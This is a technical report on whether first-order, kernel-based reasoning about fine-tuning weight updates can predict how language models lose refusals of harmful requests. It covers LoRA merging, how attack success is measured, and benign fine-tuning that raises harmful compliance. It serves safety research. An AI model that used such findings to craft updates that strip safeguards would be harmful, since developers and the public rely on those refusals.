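# When linear reasoning about weight updates predicts changes in refusal and harmful behaviour

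## What it means to reason linearly about a weight update

Reasoning linearly about a weight update means treating the change that further training makes to a language model's weights as a sum of parts, and predicting the change in behaviour by adding up the effects each part would have alone. Researchers rely on this when they merge models, try to subtract an unwanted behaviour, or forecast whether a round of training will make a model less safe. The weight changes add exactly, but it is an assumption that their effects on behaviour also add. For refusals of harmful requests, that assumption holds in some settings and fails in others.

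### Weights, fine-tuning and refusal

A language model takes the text so far and computes a score, or logit, for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. It turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Most of the computation is multiplication by large tables of numbers, called weights, which are learned during training. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has about eight billion weights. The symbol θ stands for the full list of a model's weights.

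Training on a large amount of text produces a model that will continue any document. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and turn down dangerous ones, which makes it an aligned chat model. If a user asks how to build a bomb, the model responds with a refusal, such as "I can't help with that".

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little more, on a smaller set of examples, to suit it to some purpose. The weight update Δθ is the difference between the weights after and before. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write fine-tuning as a search for the update that makes the example answers most probable:

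minimise over Δθ: Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here uᵢ is a user's message, sᵢ is the standing instructions that precede it, and aᵢ is the answer the model should learn to give. The loss, −log p, is small when the model gives the example answer a high probability. If the examples contain no harmful requests, no term in the sum rewards the model for continuing to refuse them. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on such benign examples weakened refusal in Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, though less than training on harmful examples did.

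It is hard to tell which benign data have this effect just by looking at them. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compares 138 fine-tuned models. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused to explain how to rob a bank. After 200 training steps on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions with answers, it began to lay out a plan. After the same training on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, it still refused. Across 288 harmful test requests, the original model complied with 0.7%, the models from three Alpaca runs with 34.4% to 59.0%, and those from three GSM8K runs with 0.3% each.

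Each of those runs started from the same θ and produced a list of changes to the same weights. So the Alpaca update contains something that weakens refusal, which the GSM8K update either lacks or cancels with something else. The goal of a linear account is to identify that something and use it to predict how an update will change refusal.

### Why weights always add

Many fine-tunes in this literature, including the ones above, use LoRA, a method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced to make fine-tuning cheap. Take one weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. LoRA leaves W₀ alone and trains two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, where r is small. Their product has the same shape as W₀, and the new weights are

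W = W₀ + ΔW = W₀ + BA.

B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the method cut the file needed for each fine-tune from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Hu and colleagues also point out that subtracting BA restores the original model, and a different B′A′ can then be added for another task. The subtraction is exact apart from rounding error because it is just arithmetic on the weights.

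We can likewise write any update as Δθ = Δ_task + Δ_safety by choosing any vector as Δ_safety and calling the remainder Δ_task. We can do this without assuming anything about the model. In this report, calling a decomposition additive also assumes that each part has its own effect on behaviour, which the other part doesn't change. The popular practice of adding and subtracting "task vectors", which are updates that each come from training on one task, relies on this kind of assumption.

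That assumption contains two properties. Write E(Δ) for the change in some measured quantity when the weights move from θ to θ + Δ.

- **Scaling:** E(αΔ) = αE(Δ). Half the update gives half the effect.
- **Superposition:** E(Δ₁ + Δ₂) = E(Δ₁) + E(Δ₂). Two updates together give the sum of their effects.

Safety can change far out of proportion to the size of a weight change. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved the weights of four aligned models step by step along random directions and measured safety at each point. Safety stayed flat near the aligned weights and then dropped almost all at once. When safety follows a curve of that shape, half of a move may have no effect even though the full move removes the model's refusals.

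Superposition can fail even where scaling is perfect. Suppose a two-layer toy network multiplies its input by one weight and the result by another, and the input and both weights are 1, so the output is 1. Raising either weight alone by 0.5 raises the output by 0.5, and raising it by 1 raises the output by 1. But raising both weights by 1 gives an output of 2 × 2 = 4, a rise of 3 where superposition predicts 2. The extra 1 is the product of the two changes. A language model stacks dozens of layers in this way, with nonlinear functions between them, so such products can arise in a great many places. A test that scales one update at a time would not detect any of them.

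### Outputs, losses and rates

The claim that the effects of two weight updates add may be about changes in outputs, in losses or in rates of behaviour. Evidence about whether one of these kinds of change adds does not establish whether the others do.

The claim that outputs add is about the logits on a given prompt. It holds exactly within a single matrix multiplication, since (W₀ + ΔW₁ + ΔW₂)x = W₀x + ΔW₁x + ΔW₂x for any input x. Across a whole network it can hold only approximately, for the reason the toy network shows, and the accuracy of the approximation depends on the size and direction of the updates.

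Changes in loss need not add even if changes in outputs do. Suppose two tokens compete and their logits are equal, so the correct one has probability one half and the loss is 0.69. An update that puts the correct token's logit 2 above the other lowers the loss by 0.57, to 0.13. Two such updates whose outputs add exactly put it 4 above, and the loss is then 0.02. The total fall is 0.67, whereas adding the separate falls gives 1.13. That would make the loss negative, which is impossible because the loss is −log p and p is at most 1.

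Changes in rates of behaviour may not add even when changes in token scores do. The harmful compliance rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Suppose a model always picks the top-scoring token, and on some prompt the opening of a refusal outscores the opening of a compliant answer by 3. If two updates each shrink that lead by 2 and their effects add, neither changes the refusal alone, but together they turn it into an answer. Adding their separate effects on the rate would miss this change. When rates are high, adding can instead predict too large an increase. In the data of Cao and colleagues, one Alpaca run raised Llama's harmful compliance by 58.3 percentage points, and one run on Dolly, another collection of general instructions, raised it by 56.9. Adding both to the starting rate of 0.7% gives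 a forecast of 115.9% for the combined update.

### Adding LoRA factors is not adding LoRA updates

LoRA sets a trap for anyone who tests superposition, because a LoRA file stores B and A and not their product. It is easy to add the files. But

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁,

and only B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ is the sum of the two updates. A case with two-by-two matrices makes the difference visible. Let B₁ be the column (1, 0) and A₁ the row (1, 0), and let B₂ be the column (0, 1) and A₂ the row (0, 1). Then:

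```
B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ = [1 0]      (B₁+B₂)(A₁+A₂) = [1 1]
              [0 1]                       [1 1]
```

The two off-diagonal products, B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, are cross terms that neither fine-tune produced. *Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (2026) calls such products "chimeric" because one factor was trained on one user's data and the other on someone else's. Averaging the factors, as some systems do when many users each train a LoRA on private data, also shrinks the wanted terms. With two equally weighted users, each user's own product enters at a quarter of its size instead of half.

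The damage can be large. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) compares both ways of merging LoRA fine-tunes of an image classifier on eight tasks. Adding the products gave an average accuracy of 74.1%, adding the factors separately 62.4%. With a larger classifier the figures were 79.8% and 75.7%. These are image models and the measure is accuracy, so the numbers do not carry over to refusal. They do mean that a failed merge of LoRA files is no evidence against superposition until one knows that the experimenter added the products. (An exact sum does fit the LoRA format: set B₁ and B₂ side by side and stack A₁ on A₂, at the price of doubling r.)

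### How researchers measure refusal and harm

To measure harmful behaviour, researchers start with a list of harmful requests. AdvBench, a widely used list, has 520. Qi and colleagues wrote 330, thirty for each of eleven uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. The model responds to every request, and some procedure then decides which responses count as harmful.

The simplest procedure is keyword matching, which counts an answer as a refusal if it contains any phrase from a fixed list and as compliance otherwise. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, print a common list of 37 phrases. It includes "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", but also "never" and "is not", which could appear in usable instructions for causing harm. Keyword matching can also count a harmless answer as a successful attack. Asked for fake news, a model may produce an absurd headline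 about a pizza-powered Tesla and add that the story is false, but the answer counts as a success because it contains no phrase on the list. Peng and colleagues found that a keyword detector counted a base model's answer as a refusal when the model, which had no safety training, had only repeated the safety instructions in its prompt.

The usual alternative is a judge, a second language model that reads the request and the answer. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness and reported the share that scored 5. Other judges sort answers into classes, which requires rules for ambiguous cases. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a disclaimer followed by the dangerous content as compliance, and an on-topic answer with nothing usable in it as refusal.

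Judges do better than phrase lists overall, though not by a huge margin. Wan and colleagues labelled 1,040 answers by hand and found 48 harmful ones. Keyword matching missed 7 of these and wrongly flagged 27 others, while the best judge missed 9 and wrongly flagged 8. For plain refusal, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that WildGuard, a classifier built for the purpose, agreed with human readers on 96.3% of answers, compared with 90.0% for phrase matching. Asking only whether a model refused, yes or no, suits some newer models less well. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training that moved GPT-5 away from flat refusals toward safe partial answers and redirections, which a phrase list may count as compliance.

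Which model looks safer can also depend on the choice of measure. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, compared defences against harmful fine-tuning. The defence that led to the least harmful content, by an automatic moderation score, was not the one that led to the most refusals. They used ten prompts and one run per defence, so the result is little more than an illustration.

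### Direction, ranking and size

A linear account of a weight update can predict the direction of a safety change, its rank among other updates, or its size. For example, it might predict that harmful compliance will rise, that one of five updates will weaken refusal most, or that harmful compliance will rise by 40 points. A method that predicts sizes correctly also ranks updates correctly, and a correct ranking that includes the unchanged aligned model also gives the direction of each change. These implications don't hold in reverse, so success at ranking is weak evidence that a method can predict sizes.

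Measurement error affects the size of a measured difference more than the ordering, unless the difference is small. When Wan and colleagues ran eight evaluators on identical answers, all eight rated one attack method far more successful than another, but the gap ranged from 58.1 to 91.0 points. Two evaluators disagreed about which of two models was more vulnerable when the models were within a point of each other according to hand labels. Changing the cutoff on one judge's 1–5 scale moved a reported rate from 4.6% to 1.3%. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) reports that keyword matching missed between 7% and 30.5% of refusals, depending on how the model was trained, and its stated policy is to "lean on orderings rather than magnitudes".

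Even the direction of a very small change can be hard to predict. Llama's move from 0.7% to 0.3% after GSM8K is a drop from two requests to one out of 288, and it would be unwise to credit any theory with predicting it. The three Alpaca runs differed only in the random seed, yet they ended almost 25 points apart. Knowing the dataset is enough to predict the direction of those changes, but predicting their size would require at least looking at the update each run produced.

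## Theory and tests of the linear regime in fine-tuning

### The first-order expansion and its error

Once a fine-tuning run has produced an update Δθ, there is a simple way to predict its effect on an output. Measure how sensitive the output is to each weight at the start, multiply by how far that weight moved, and add up the results. Write f(x; θ) for a single number that the model computes on input x. It could be the logit of one token, or the refusal margin, which is how far the score for beginning a refusal exceeds the score for beginning to comply. The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) lists the sensitivity of f to every weight at the starting weights θ₀. The first-order prediction is then

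f(x; θ₀ + Δθ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·Δθ.

The last term satisfies both scaling and superposition, so the effects of two updates on the output add if the approximation is accurate for each update and for their sum.

To find the error, move in a straight line from θ₀ to θ₀ + Δθ, and let s run from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. At each point f changes at the rate ∇f(x; θ₀ + sΔθ)·Δθ. The prediction uses the starting gradient for the whole journey, so its error is

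R = ∫₀¹ [∇f(x; θ₀ + sΔθ) − ∇f(x; θ₀)]·Δθ ds.

Suppose the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. A fraction s of the way along the update, it has changed by at most Ls‖Δθ‖, where ‖Δθ‖ is the length of the update. Multiplying by ‖Δθ‖ and integrating over s from 0 to 1 gives |R| ≤ ½L‖Δθ‖², where R is the error of the linear prediction. Halving the update therefore halves the predicted effect but cuts the bound on the error to a quarter.

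In the toy network of two multiplied weights, raising both from 1 to 2 raises the output by 3, while the first-order prediction is 2. Raising both from 1 to 1.1 raises the output by 0.21, and the prediction is 0.2. The error falls from a third of the true change to about a twentieth.

L is hard to find for a language model, and it depends on x. An update much smaller than the weights can still produce a large error if the gradient changes quickly along the way, and the same update can be in the linear range for some prompts and outside it for others. The leading part of R is ½Δθ·HΔθ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of f. For a sum of two updates, this includes the cross term Δ₁·HΔ₂, which is the leading error in superposition.

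### How training on one input moves the output on another

Fine-tuning builds its update from gradient steps, and the same expansion tells us what each step does. Take one step on a training input x′, with loss ℓ and learning rate η. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is χ∇f(x′; θ₀), where χ = ∂ℓ/∂f is how fast the loss rises as the output rises. The step moves the weights against that gradient:

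Δθ = −ηχ∇f(x′; θ₀).

Putting this into the first-order expansion for another input x gives

f(x; θ₀ + Δθ) − f(x; θ₀) ≈ −ηχ ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀) = −ηχ K(x, x′).

K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It is large when the outputs on x and x′ are sensitive to the same weights in the same way, and zero when the gradients of the two outputs are at right angles.

In the toy network the gradient at input x is (x, x), so K(x, x′) = 2xx′. We train it for one step on x′ = 1 towards a target of 2, with loss ½(f − 2)² and η = 0.1. The output at x′ starts at 1, so χ = −1. At x = 3 the kernel predicts a rise of 0.1 × 2 × 3 × 1 = 0.6. The step takes both weights to 1.1 and the output at x = 3 from 3 to 3.63, a rise of 0.63, which is close to the prediction.

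For refusal, x would be a harmful request and x′ an ordinary training example. The function f would be the refusal margin on x and the answer's token scores on x′. Training on Alpaca weakened Llama's refusals, while training on GSM8K did not. A linear explanation would be that Alpaca's gradients overlap with the refusal margin's gradient in a way that lowers the margin, and that GSM8K's do so much less.

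Over many steps the contributions add up, provided that the gradients hold still:

f(x; θ_T) − f(x; θ₀) ≈ −η Σₜ χₜ K(x, xₜ).

Each training example then contributes one term to a sum, but χₜ depends on what the model has learned by step t. If two datasets are identical, a model trained on the first has little left to learn from the second, so training on both does not produce twice the update. Superposition in the linear regime applies to adding finished updates. It doesn't imply that the update from mixed data equals the sum of the updates from each dataset alone.

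### When the kernel stays fixed

K depends on the weights, so it generally changes during training. In *Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) studied fully connected networks whose weights start as random draws from a normal distribution. They proved that, as the width of the hidden layers goes to infinity, the kernel at the start of training converges to a fixed function that depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the starting weights. They also proved that, in this limit, the kernel stays constant throughout training as long as the total training signal stays bounded. Each hidden unit changes less as the layers widen, but the units' combined change still affects the output.

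With squared loss, training then has an exact solution, fₜ = f* + e^(−tΠ)(f₀ − f*), where f* is the target function and Π is the operator that applies the kernel. The error shrinks fastest along the patterns in the data to which the kernel gives the most weight. A fine-tuned language model satisfies none of the theorem's main conditions, because its width is finite, it has attention layers, and its starting weights come from pretraining.

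Width turns out not to be essential. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, traced the same behaviour to the scale of the model's output. Any smooth model stays close to its linear approximation at the very beginning of training. They call training "lazy" when it stays close until training stops. For squared loss they derive a condition that guarantees this:

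‖f(θ₀) − y*‖ · ‖D²f(θ₀)‖ / ‖Df(θ₀)‖² ≪ 1.

Here y* is the target, and Df and D²f are the first and second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. To reach the target, the weights must move by roughly the distance to it divided by the slope Df. This movement changes the slope by the size of the movement times D²f. Dividing that change by Df gives the slope's relative change, which the condition requires to be small. Multiplying the model's output by a large constant α makes the relative change small, as long as the distance to the target stays bounded, because with a steeper slope the weights can move less to reach the target.

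Chizat and colleagues also bound the error. Suppose that near the start f changes by at most G per unit of weight movement and its derivative by at most L, and let D be the starting distance from αf to the target. After about n steps of a suitable size, the gap between the real and the linearised model, as a fraction of D, is at most

(n²/α) · (L/G²) · D.

The result assumes squared loss and an α large enough to keep the weights within the region where G and L apply. Training for ten times as many steps makes the bound on the gap a hundred times larger. The actual gap may be much smaller than the bound, but a first-order prediction has a weaker guarantee after a long run than after a short one.

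Lazy training can hurt performance. In one experiment, Chizat and colleagues generated data from a small network with three hidden units and trained a larger two-layer network to fit it. When the larger network started with small weights, its hidden units turned to match the three that had produced the data. Training was lazy when the starting weights were large. The units barely moved, and the network did worse on new data even though it also reached almost zero training loss. Deep image classifiers also performed worse when the researchers forced them into the lazy regime. Non-lazy training, often called feature learning, changes what the network's internal units respond to, which also changes the gradients that a first-order prediction depends on.

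"Features" can be a confusing word here. In the lazy regime the gradients stay fixed, but the hidden activations can still move. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, separate the two for a classifier f(x) = Vφ(x) + b, where φ(x) is the final hidden vector and V the output layer. They write its kernel as

K(x, x′) = P(x, x′) + F(x, x′).

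P comes from training the output layer on fixed features and depends only on the inner product φ(x)·φ(x′). F comes from training the layers below and depends on how φ responds to their weights. F can be large even if the model is exactly linear in its weights. When F is large, training on one input can change the model's output on another input whose hidden vector is unrelated, because both depend on the lower layers. A test that compares only hidden vectors would not detect this effect.

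### Where the kernel matched fine-tuning, and where it did not

A pretrained model does not start from random weights, so a theory of its fine-tuning needs another reason for the kernel to stay constant. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2023) gives one based on how well the model can already do the task. To classify a film review, one can attach a new, untrained output layer to the model, or add a prompt such as "This is" followed by a blank and compare the model's scores for "great" and "terrible". The prompt turns the task into the kind of blank-filling used in pretraining.

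"A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning" calls a task natural if χ, the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, goes to zero on every example as the pretrained model becomes infinitely wide, so that a big enough model would need no further training. For natural tasks, and for networks whose outputs stay stable but trainable as width grows, the paper proves that each fine-tuning step's effect matches its first-order prediction and that the gradients of the output with respect to the weights stay close to their starting values. A task that requires an untrained output layer is not natural, because χ does not vanish at the start of fine-tuning, however wide the model is.

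This condition suggests that a linear approximation is less likely to hold for fine-tuning on harmful answers than for benign fine-tuning. For the usual language-model loss, χ for the correct token is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives that token before the update. If an aligned model gives the opening of a harmful answer a probability of 0.001, χ is −0.999, close to its maximum magnitude of 1. If it gives the opening of an ordinary answer a probability of 0.8, χ is −0.2. This comparison is an inference from the theory, and Malladi and colleagues did not test it.

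They did extend the theory to Adam, the optimiser behind most fine-tuning of language models. Adam scales each weight's step using running averages of past gradients. Early in training with a small learning rate, each step reduces to a fixed distance in the direction given by the gradient's sign. The kernel becomes

K_sign(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·sign(∇f(x′; θ₀)),

and one step changes the output on x by about −η sign(χ) K_sign(x, x′). The size of χ has dropped out, so an example that the model nearly gets right pushes the weights as hard as one it gets badly wrong. This form applies only early on. Malladi and colleagues cite a result by Littwin and Yang that no kernel can describe Adam in general when the batches are large.

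For their experiments they fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million weights that fills in blanks, on 14 classification tasks. In the main runs each label had 16 or 64 training examples, and they repeated every run on five random samples of the data. They then used the kernel at the starting weights to solve the same tasks without fine-tuning. These are some of the accuracies with 64 examples per label and plain gradient descent:

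| Task | Fine-tuning | Fixed kernel |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| MR (sentiment) | 85.6% | 86.4% |
| AG News (topic of a news item) | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 68.7% | 60.4% |
| SNLI (the same question) | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| TREC (type of question) | 93.2% | 77.8% |

Without a prompt, the kernel fell up to 16 points behind fine-tuning on tasks where the gap was only 3 points with a prompt.

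Malladi and colleagues also checked directly whether fine-tuning was linear, because matching accuracy does not show that it was. They put the weight update from fine-tuning into the first-order expansion and measured how well the resulting linearised model did the task. They also compared the kernel before and after training. Eight of the 14 tasks consistently passed all the checks. On AG News, the fixed kernel solved the task even though fine-tuning with Adam did not behave linearly. They suggest that a very small learning rate could have solved the task, and that the larger one that worked best took the model along a more complicated path.

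The five tasks that consistently failed were TREC, MNLI, SNLI, QNLI and MPQA, and Malladi and colleagues attribute the failures to the prompts. TREC's prompt was only a colon. In MNLI and SNLI, joining two sentences with the word "Maybe" produced ungrammatical text. MPQA's inputs were often only a word or two long, which did not suit a prompt written to follow a full sentence. These explanations came after the results, and the entailment tasks do not fit them well. The pretrained model was already far better than chance on MNLI and SNLI, where the kernel did badly, and close to chance on QNLI and RTE, which the kernel could often solve. This is the opposite of what one would expect if linearity came simply from starting near the answer.

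The thresholds were also generous. A linearised model passed if it recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning. Such a model gets the direction of the change right but could underestimate its size by a factor of two. The kernel check allowed an average distance of up to 2.0 between entries before and after training. If that distance is relative to the entry's own size, as the paper's description suggests, a typical entry could triple and still pass. Malladi and colleagues say they set the limits by hand for ease of presentation and urge readers to look at the underlying numbers.

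They also show theoretically that if full fine-tuning with gradient descent shows kernel behaviour, then LoRA with a large enough rank r has nearly the same kernel, because its thin matrices act as a random projection that roughly preserves inner products between gradients. This does not imply that LoRA is linear where full fine-tuning is not.

### Forcing fine-tuning to stay linear

If ordinary fine-tuning is linear only sometimes, one could change the training so that it is linear more often. Some researchers train the linearised model itself, for example so that separately learned tasks combine better. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, keep the real model and add a penalty for leaving the starting weights:

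minimise over θ: Σᵢ loss(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖².

A larger λ holds the weights closer to θ₀. The penalty is switched off whenever moving further from θ₀ would reduce the loss, so that it doesn't undo progress.

Their main theorem compares the real model after training time t with a linearised model that has trained for the same time. Let D be the starting distance between the model's outputs and the targets, and let G and L again limit how fast the outputs and their gradients change with the weights. For a constant λ, the gap between the two models' outputs is at most

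b · (t − (1 − e^(−λt))/λ), where b = 2G²D(4LD/λ + 1).

The proof assumes squared loss, very small gradient steps, and weights that stay inside a ball of radius r around θ₀ where G and L hold. A penalty of at least 2DG/r keeps the weights there indefinitely; with a weaker penalty, the guarantee holds only for a limited time. The bound grows with t² at first, as in Chizat and colleagues' result, and later in proportion to t. It never levels off, even though the penalty permanently limits how far the weights can move.

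Because of the "+ 1" in b, the bound would be positive even if the model were perfectly linear and L were zero. In the proof, the real model trains with the penalty and the linearised one without it, so part of the gap between them comes from the penalty, not curvature. The theorem also compares two models that followed separate training paths, whereas someone who already has an update Δθ needs to know how far its real effect is from ∇f·Δθ.

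Rahimi Afzal and colleagues measured the gap on RoBERTa-base with LoRA, on SST-2 and on CoLA, a task about whether sentences are grammatical. Their experiments used AdamW, a variant of Adam, and the usual classification loss, so they went beyond what the theorem covers. The table gives the distance the weights moved and the gap in outputs for some of the penalties they tried:

| λ | CoLA: distance | CoLA: gap | SST-2: distance | SST-2: gap |
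|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 0.29 | 1.71 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 0.34 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 1.39 | 0.37 | 2.64 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.27 | 0.52 | 3.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.28 | 1.59 | 3.40 |
| 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 2.52 | 2.79 |

Strong penalties shrank the gap with little loss of accuracy until λ reached 50, where accuracy on CoLA fell from about 80% to 75%. But the gap did not closely follow how far the weights moved. On SST-2, reducing the penalty from its smallest nonzero value to zero let the weights move over 50% farther, yet the gap shrank. On CoLA, the gap peaked at λ = 5 before falling and rising again.

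The size of these gaps is hard to judge without knowing how much the outputs changed in total. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also report the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. On SST-2 it ranged from 0.32 to 0.58. For comparison, a model that gives the two labels 90% and 10% has a divergence of about 0.55 from one that gives them 40% and 60%. If the reported values are averages per example, the linearised model can't reliably predict the size of a change on a single input.

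For LoRA, Rahimi Afzal and colleagues linearise in the trainable matrices B and A, but the weight update ΔW is their product, BA. Some of the gap may therefore come from multiplying two changing matrices rather than from the model's response to the finished ΔW.

The smoothness assumption also needs more evidence than the paper gives. The paper estimates how fast the outputs change as the input changes, and finds that this rate barely varies near the starting weights. But G and L in the theorem are about changes in the weights.

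The fixed kernel had some success at predicting how fine-tuning runs would rank. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues computed its condition number, roughly the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue, from only 32 training examples before any fine-tuning. In theory, a lower number should mean lower loss. On GPT-2, it ranked three datasets correctly by final accuracy. On OPT-125M, it ranked IMDb ahead of Yelp, although IMDb ended at 70.0% and Yelp at 82.1%. The pattern was also inconsistent across different choices of layers on RoBERTa. Computing the kernel for Yelp took 245 seconds, compared with almost 13 hours for fine-tuning, so even a rough ranking might be useful.

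### A larger model: Llama-3-8B

*Where You Backpropagate Matters* (Kowsher and Chen, 2026) examined Llama-3-8B, which is about sixty times larger than RoBERTa-base and closer in size to current chat models. Kowsher and Chen wanted to save memory by computing gradients through only some of the token positions in each training text. They justified their choice of positions with NTK theory, so they needed to know whether fine-tuning stayed near the linear regime.

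They first measured how far the weights moved during fine-tuning on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. In every group of weight matrices, the average change was below 1.1% of the matrix's original size, and across the whole model it was below 0.8%. The attention layers' value and output matrices moved most, and their key and query matrices least.

Kowsher and Chen point out that this is only indirect evidence, because small weight changes can still rotate the kernel. They also found that going from 10 trainable positions to all of them on BoolQ increased each group's movement by less than 25%. The same change when fine-tuning on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, raised the average loss of accuracy on four other benchmarks from 0.1 points to 6.6. The comparison is loose because the datasets differ, but it suggests that the length of an update is a poor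 guide to its side effects.

They then compared a kernel before and after training, using a score that equals 1 when the two have the same shape. On BoolQ every score was above 0.95, with a median of 0.98. On ARC-Challenge the scores were between 0.92 and 0.97, and nearly all of the change happened in the first of four passes through the data. This is encouraging for treating longer training as linear, because the error bounds alone don't rule out a gap that keeps growing.

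However, the kernel they compared is built from inner products of hidden vectors. It corresponds to what Tomihari and Sato call P, and it leaves out F, the part that comes from training the layers below. The score is also most sensitive to the strongest directions in the kernel, so a change in a weak direction would hardly affect it. Kowsher and Chen found that only a few directions carry most of the signal in the kernels they studied. The paper that reports the score did not put the update into a first-order expansion and compare the predicted outputs with the real ones, as Malladi and colleagues had done with RoBERTa. It concludes only that the results support a local linear approximation but "do not establish exact laziness".

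### None of these tests measured refusal

RoBERTa-base, GPT-2 and OPT-125M are not chat models and have no trained refusals to lose. Kowsher and Chen used the base version of Llama-3-8B, which had not been instruction-tuned. One of their other benchmarks concerns safety, but it tests whether vision models recognise dangerous content in images, not whether models decline requests.

The results therefore don't establish how accurate a first-order prediction of refusal would be. The error R is specific to a particular output on a particular prompt. These researchers measured linearity mainly on data from the same task as the training examples, whereas the safety concern with benign fine-tuning is how the model responds to harmful requests that look nothing like the training data. An update could change the answers to science questions almost linearly while the refusal margin on a request for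 bomb-making instructions changed very nonlinearly. The margin could also change linearly even on tasks that failed the tests for kernel behaviour.

Until someone tests first-order predictions of refusal directly, the theory gives a reason to try them after short, benign fine-tuning at low learning rates, mainly to predict the direction of the change. It gives less reason to trust them after long runs, high learning rates or training on harmful answers. A simple direct test would take the gradient of the refusal margin at the aligned weights for each harmful request, compute its dot product with the fine-tuning update, and compare the result with the margin's actual change. Repeating this with half the update would test whether the change scales linearly, and applying a second update, alone and then together with the first, would test whether their effects add.

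## How changes in output scores become changes in refusal rates

Even if the first-order expansion exactly predicted the change in refusal margin on every harmful request, predicting the harmful compliance rate would still require mapping scores to behaviour. That mapping is nonlinear, so effects that add in the scores may not add in the rate.

### One prompt

Take a prompt to which a model has only two ways of starting its answer, one that refuses and one that complies. Let m be the refusal margin, the first logit minus the second. The softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, gives refusal the probability

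p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

Solving for m gives m = log(p / (1 − p)), so here the margin is also the log-odds of refusal. At m = 6 the odds are about 403 to 1 and the model refuses 99.8% of the time. An update that lowers the log-odds by 3 divides the odds by about 20 and reduces the refusal rate to 95.3%, a drop of 4.5 percentage points. A second update with the same effect also gives 95.3% on its own. Adding the two drops predicts a refusal rate of about 91% with both updates, but together they lower the log-odds to 0, so the model refuses half the time.

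The error changes sign lower on the curve. If refusal starts at 50%, one such update lowers it to 4.7% and both together lower it to 0.2%, but adding the two separate drops predicts a refusal rate of about minus 41%.

Forecasting from the gradient of p is even worse, because the slope of the curve, p(1 − p), rises from 0.0025 at m = 6 to 0.25 at m = 0. A first-order prediction of p from the starting point would give a combined drop of 1.5 percentage points instead of 50. Predicting the margin linearly and then converting it to a probability is safer.

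There is decent evidence that log-odds can add in this way, but it doesn't come from weight updates. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) changed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's yes-or-no answers both by putting up to 128 example answers from a persona, such as a psychopathic one, into the prompt and by adding a vector to Llama's hidden activations. They fitted a model in which the two effects add in log-odds and behaviour follows the S-shaped curve above. Its predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the real probabilities. Near the middle of the curve, a small change in the number of examples or the steering strength could flip the behaviour.

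On the flat part of the curve, scores can change a lot without a visible effect on refusals. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) compares 658 pairs of prompts on one aligned model, all chosen because the rewritten prompt drew no detectable refusal. The average log-probability of "I can't fulfill that request." was −24.5 on the original prompts and −8.4 on the rewritten ones. That makes the sentence about ten million times more likely, but its typical probability is still about 0.02%. The comparison is between prompts, not between models before and after an update, but an update could also change scores this much without a visible effect.

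### Many prompts with different margins

Under greedy decoding, where the model always picks the top-scoring token, each prompt in the two-way example produces a refusal or it doesn't. The refusal rate is then the share of prompts whose margin is above zero. Suppose the margins on a test set follow a bell curve with mean 6 and standard deviation 2, and an update lowers all of them equally:

| Fall in every margin | Refusal rate |
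|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% |
| 3 | 93.3% |
| 6 | 50.0% |
| 9 | 6.7% |
| 12 | 0.1% |

This curve is also S-shaped, but its shape comes from the spread of the margins. If the standard deviation were 1 instead of 2, the refusal rate would drop from 97.7% at a fall of 4 to 2.3% at a fall of 8. If all the prompts had the same margin, the curve would be a single step.

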